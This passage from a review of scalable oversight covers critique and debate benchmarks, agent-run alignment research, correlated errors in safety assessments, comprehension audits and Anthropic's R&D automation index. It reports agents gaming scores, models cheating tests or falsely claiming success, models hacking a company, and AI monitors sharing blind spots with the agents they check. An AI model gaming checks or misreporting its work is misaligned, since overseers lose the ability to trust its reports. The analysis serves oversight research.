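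Even experts found some of the questions difficult. In the medical set, neither clinician agreed with the answer key on 97 of the 319 questions, so the team marked those as unreliable and left them out of the scores.

Recchia and colleagues then tested eight models, the newest from spring 2025, as critics. Each model first decided whether a solution (or, in CELS, a sentence) was correct or flawed. If it was flawed, the model also had to name the error, and a Claude model compared its answer with the expert's. The table gives the best score by any model.

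| Dataset | Verdict, best model (F1) | Verdict, experts (F1) | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | not tested | 69% | not tested |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| Python650, arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Python650, right verdict for a wrong reason | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |
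| CELS, law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The best models matched or beat individual experts on much of this. Their large lead on the medical questions may be inflated, because the questions and answers had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. On the science questions, the best model named the error 69% of the time. When o3 could compare the flawed solution with the correct one, its description of the error matched the experts' 79% of the time, so some errors were hard to find without knowing the answer.

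Recognising a flawed solution and explaining the flaw turned out to be different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many correct verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the errors. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

Models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them. Experts found it in 26%, so some of these faults may be debatable. Research papers often contain this kind of error, since a true claim can rest on a flawed experiment. A reader who sees a correct conclusion has no reason to look for a mistake.

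Recchia and colleagues tested the critics without a person relying on them, so the critics' scores don't show whether critique or debate helps a judge. The datasets could be used to test this. Llama 3.3 70B, which was clearly weaker than the other models on several of the tasks, could be the judge, and a stronger model could advise it. The judge's answers could then be checked against the experts' notes to see whether it had found the real error. The team acknowledges, though, that the planted errors may differ from those a deceptive model would choose.

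### Claims that don't split into parts

Debate works well on the wheat paper because the dispute depends on one date that the judge can look up. Some arguments can't be reduced to a single fact like this. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides the claim into a thousand parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick standard test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one part must be false. But nobody knows a fast way to find out which, and neither debater can point to the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A long research argument could have the same problem without anyone intending it.

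The paper solves this by having the second debater estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. If one part in a thousand is false, a small doubt about every part is nearly accurate and adds up to serious doubt about the whole claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already removed another unrealistic assumption from the original theory, that an honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation. Both papers give mathematical results about idealised debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes into account that a person may get even a simple check wrong, and its guarantees depend on how often this happens.

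None of this helps much with a question such as whether the wheat result matters to farmers. Competent experts may disagree about it even when they accept every fact in the paper, so there may be no decisive point for the judge to look up. Elasky and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results carry over to tasks that software can't check. Two debaters built on the same model might also share a mistaken belief and so never argue about it.

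### Few tests on whole papers

The tests described so far used summaries, short programs, mathematics problems, detective stories and pairs of statements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to research, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, but these were single claims rather than full papers. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four newly recruited people assessed an AI critique of a full paper, an ICLR 2025 submission that the researchers had chosen because its reviewers disagreed. The study can't show whether the critique led people to better decisions, because it used only one paper and that paper had no known correct verdict.

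Google's Paper Assistant Tool already criticises whole manuscripts, but Jayaram and colleagues offered it to the papers' authors, who know the work best. A judge from another field would have more trouble telling which criticisms are right. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that as AI reviewers raise more objections, the hard part becomes deciding which ones the evidence supports. Its example is a review that accuses a paper of mixing training and test data, although the paper documents a clean separation. A labeller can check such an accusation in a minute if the text is a one-paragraph summary, but the check may take hours if it is a paper with a long appendix and thousands of lines of code. For such papers, it is less safe to assume that checking a criticism is easier than finding one.

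Researchers could test this with the papers in SPOT, whose authors have acknowledged their errors, and a set of similar papers that experts consider sound. Scientists from neighbouring fields would judge the papers without help, with a critique, or after a debate, all under the same time limit. They would have to name the error as well as give a verdict. The sound papers would show how often a critique or debate leads judges to reject good work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes natural and planted errors as complementary, so the test could also include papers with planted errors.

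## Judging automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is especially hard to judge because nobody can directly measure the most important property in time to act on it. Developers want to know whether an advanced system would behave well if it could do serious damage, but they can't put it in that position to find out. Instead, they measure substitutes, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, or whether a technique works on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide what the results imply for the real system.

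AI agents already do some of this research, mostly on problems where a score can stand in for a judge.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker model that makes mistakes. The setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to do it, work that Anthropic presented in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They scored each method by the performance gap it recovered:

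gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy with the method − weak teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 of it in five days and cost about $18,000.

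The agents never received the correct labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set was therefore used partly to select the methods it was meant to evaluate. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them.

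Results on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it applied the method poorly, but even so, a score of 0.97 on one dataset did not lead to a useful improvement in a commercial model.

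### Ten failures and their benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), seeking power and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

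Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, scored so that 1 is perfect. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), while the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall. This prevents an agent from doing well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

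The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For each failure, the team also stored one benchmark in a part of the computer that the agents couldn't read. This hidden benchmark tested the same kind of failure with different material. The one for power seeking used different games from the same collection, while the one for deception came from another source. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model.

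The last test used Petri, a tool in which one model creates situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the conversation. The agents' methods improved the results for almost every failure, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both created the situations and graded the conversations. The models being graded came from other companies, so there was no obvious reason to expect bias in their favour, but Sonnet 4.6 may apply some of the same standards of good behaviour as Opus 4.8.

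The check for side effects was weaker. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if a model's score on general knowledge, arithmetic problems or following instructions fell so far that its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 points for the method to be disqualified. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten cases. The abstract of this version therefore describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability. Another version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "largely", and the data don't support that stronger claim.

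### Twenty-eight researchers without a computer

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. The participants spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

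Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. This was a serious handicap because a method that even slightly worsens one benchmark scores zero, and the researchers couldn't detect that without running experiments. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the highest measured score would be around 63% by luck alone.

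The size of the agents' lead also depends on the choice of human figure. Anthropic reports that on deception, the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one, and both had the same central idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. So the agents may owe much of their lead to being able to test and refine their ideas. A fairer trial would give people the same computing power and 48 hours, or score only each agent's first proposal.

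In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's full training also must address many problems besides these ten.

### Errors that reviewers miss

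These experiments had benchmarks because other researchers had already worked out how to measure the failures. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when no such method exists. They argue that automated alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal).

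Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Somebody has to decide how much can be learned about the real system from each experiment and then combine the findings. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy because the criteria for success are unclear and competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are easy to supervise. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because an agent trained on human approval would learn the reviewers' mistakes.

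They support the claim that human judgement fails in this way mostly with historical examples. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Such cases show that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens. The repliCATS forecasts are more useful here. They were right about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that expert judgement is informative but far from reliable.

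Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors by current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers caught these errors, and had chosen tasks likely to provoke them, so the figures show that agents produce misleading work but don't show that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

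They argue that this will change because training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 100 of the 200. After training, the agent makes 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 9 of each, 18 in total. The work has improved, since 82 mistakes get through instead of 100. But reviewers who still think they catch half of all mistakes will believe only about 18 remain.

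Bowkis and colleagues report no measurements of this effect. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the weaker judge's grades rose while the share of correct answers fell, which suggests that training can even make the work worse. Nobody has shown the same for expert reviewers of alignment papers.

Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. The evidence is mixed on how common such errors are. Wen and colleagues failed to predict how their agents would game the score, but Africa and Nguyen, who graded the agents' papers in the shadow evaluation, found mistakes that human researchers make all the time, such as drawing a general conclusion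 from a few failed attempts.

Agents may also produce too much work for people to check, or work that people can't follow. Volume is already a problem, since Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for a person to rerun. The team made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. There is less evidence that people can't follow the agents' arguments. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, though they expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results.

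In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument holds only if no smaller failures give a warning first, and today they often do. OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Bowkis and colleagues have in mind a system capable enough to avoid visible failures until it could do serious harm, which would give no such warning.

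### Four studies with one shared flaw

Even if every study gives an honest estimate of its uncertainty, the company can still combine the results wrongly. Suppose four studies test a model for a dangerous tendency, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all four miss it with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Now suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that all four miss the tendency if it is. To keep each study's total risk at 20%, its chance of failing for other reasons has to be about 11%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. The chance that all four miss the tendency is then

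0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁴ ≈ 10%

This is about 60 times the figure for independent studies, although no individual study is less reliable. The next table shows the effect on a safety assessment if the company initially put the chance of a dangerous tendency at 30%, the studies never raise a false alarm, and all of them found nothing.

| Studies that found nothing | Chance that all would miss a real problem | Remaining chance of a problem |
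|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 7.9% |
| Four, independent | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Four, with a shared assumption | 10% | 4.1% |
| The same four, plus one independent study | 2% | 0.9% |

A company that wrongly treated the four studies as independent would estimate the risk at less than one in a thousand, when it is about one in 25. The risk would stay at about one in 25 even after a hundred more studies that depend on the same assumption, but one study that doesn't depend on it would reduce the risk to less than one in a hundred.

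Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more shared errors than human research, because copies of one model have the same training. They don't measure this, but other experiments give it some support. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. Human researchers may share errors too, since they read the same literature, and the best human idea for deception matched the agents'. A fair test would give people and agents problems with known answers and compare how often members of each group make the same mistakes.

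A model that checks another model can share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 look for cheating by agents that also ran on Opus 4.8. It confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, none of them in a method that the team reported. If the monitor and the agents had the same blind spot, this count would be too low. Even models from different companies can share preferences. The two AI judges in *LitReview Arena*, for example, agreed with each other more often than with experts.

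Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing a network of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, as safety engineers sometimes do. This can correct for shared assumptions that people know about, but not for those nobody has noticed.

### Easier tasks and better oversight

One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might also become good at designing them. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the designs. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests.

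To study whether skills learned on easy tasks carry over to difficult research, researchers could train an agent on easy tasks and test it on difficult problems that people solved after its training ended. Good results would make it more plausible that the skills carry over, though the problems that matter most may be unlike any that people have already solved.

Another reply is to improve the supervision, for example through debate, which breaks a large question into smaller ones that a person can judge. Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote the Bowkis paper, which describes two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to real models. And existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

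Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment to test their own argument. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss, although deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that training produces by accident.

### How a comprehension audit runs

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether an AI company's staff understand the AI-produced work they approve, rather than judge the work itself.

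Suppose agents have rebuilt the test that a company uses to measure deception in its models. An audit of this work would run as follows:

1. **Selection.** Auditors who have long-term access to the company's code and records choose the test, either at random or because the records suggest that people hardly looked at it.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, the results and the history of decisions. They don't yet tell the staff.
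3. **Meeting.** The staff get short notice and then answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use software to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. An auditor might ask why the test leaves out conversations in which the model refuses to answer.
4. **Grading.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process, and the group has to be familiar with the findings. Nobody has to explain what happens inside the model, since the whole field understands this poorly.
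5. **Consequences.** If an agent chose to leave out the refusals and nobody knows why, the work could fail. The company would then have to stop releasing any system that depends on the test until its staff could explain it. They could appeal, and repeated failures would bring stricter limits.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits a company would need. If a share f of its work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if f is 5%. The formula assumes independent failures, so it would overstate the chance if the auditors picked several projects from the same team. It also assumes they recognise every failure. If they recognised 70%, 17 audits would have a 96% chance of finding one when f is 25%.

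Bodkin and colleagues offer code changes in open-source AI projects as evidence that human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Because the rate also fell for other changes, AI authorship is probably only part of the explanation. Longer changes may also need fewer comments per line, and the findings may not hold at private companies.

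An audit could stop a company from relying on work that its staff can't follow. It would do much less to catch a mistaken assumption shared by four studies, because people can understand all four and still believe the assumption. Nobody had tried such an audit when Bodkin and colleagues wrote their paper, and they call their grading criteria immature. A first trial could have two teams of auditors grade the same projects separately, to see whether their grades match.

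### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic has begun to publish an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research depends on AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Slack messages and other internal records to classify the company's AI research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

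Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic says in its September post on the index that its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overstate how much Claude did, and a modest error at the boundary between two levels would greatly change the result. Suppose exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the judge rated all the AL4 work correctly but also rated a fifth of the AL3 work as AL4. The true share at AL4 would then be 10%, not the reported 26%, because 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 26%. The low figure for February doesn't rule this out, since less of the work may have been at AL3 then.

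Outside evaluators could measure this error by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could produce such an index with third-party validation. Asking the staff would not be enough, because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind, as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

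Anthropic's monitoring of its agents also relies mainly on AI judges. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. To find out what the automated review misses, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't send them. According to Ghaffary, the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. They could then check both the monitoring and the index.
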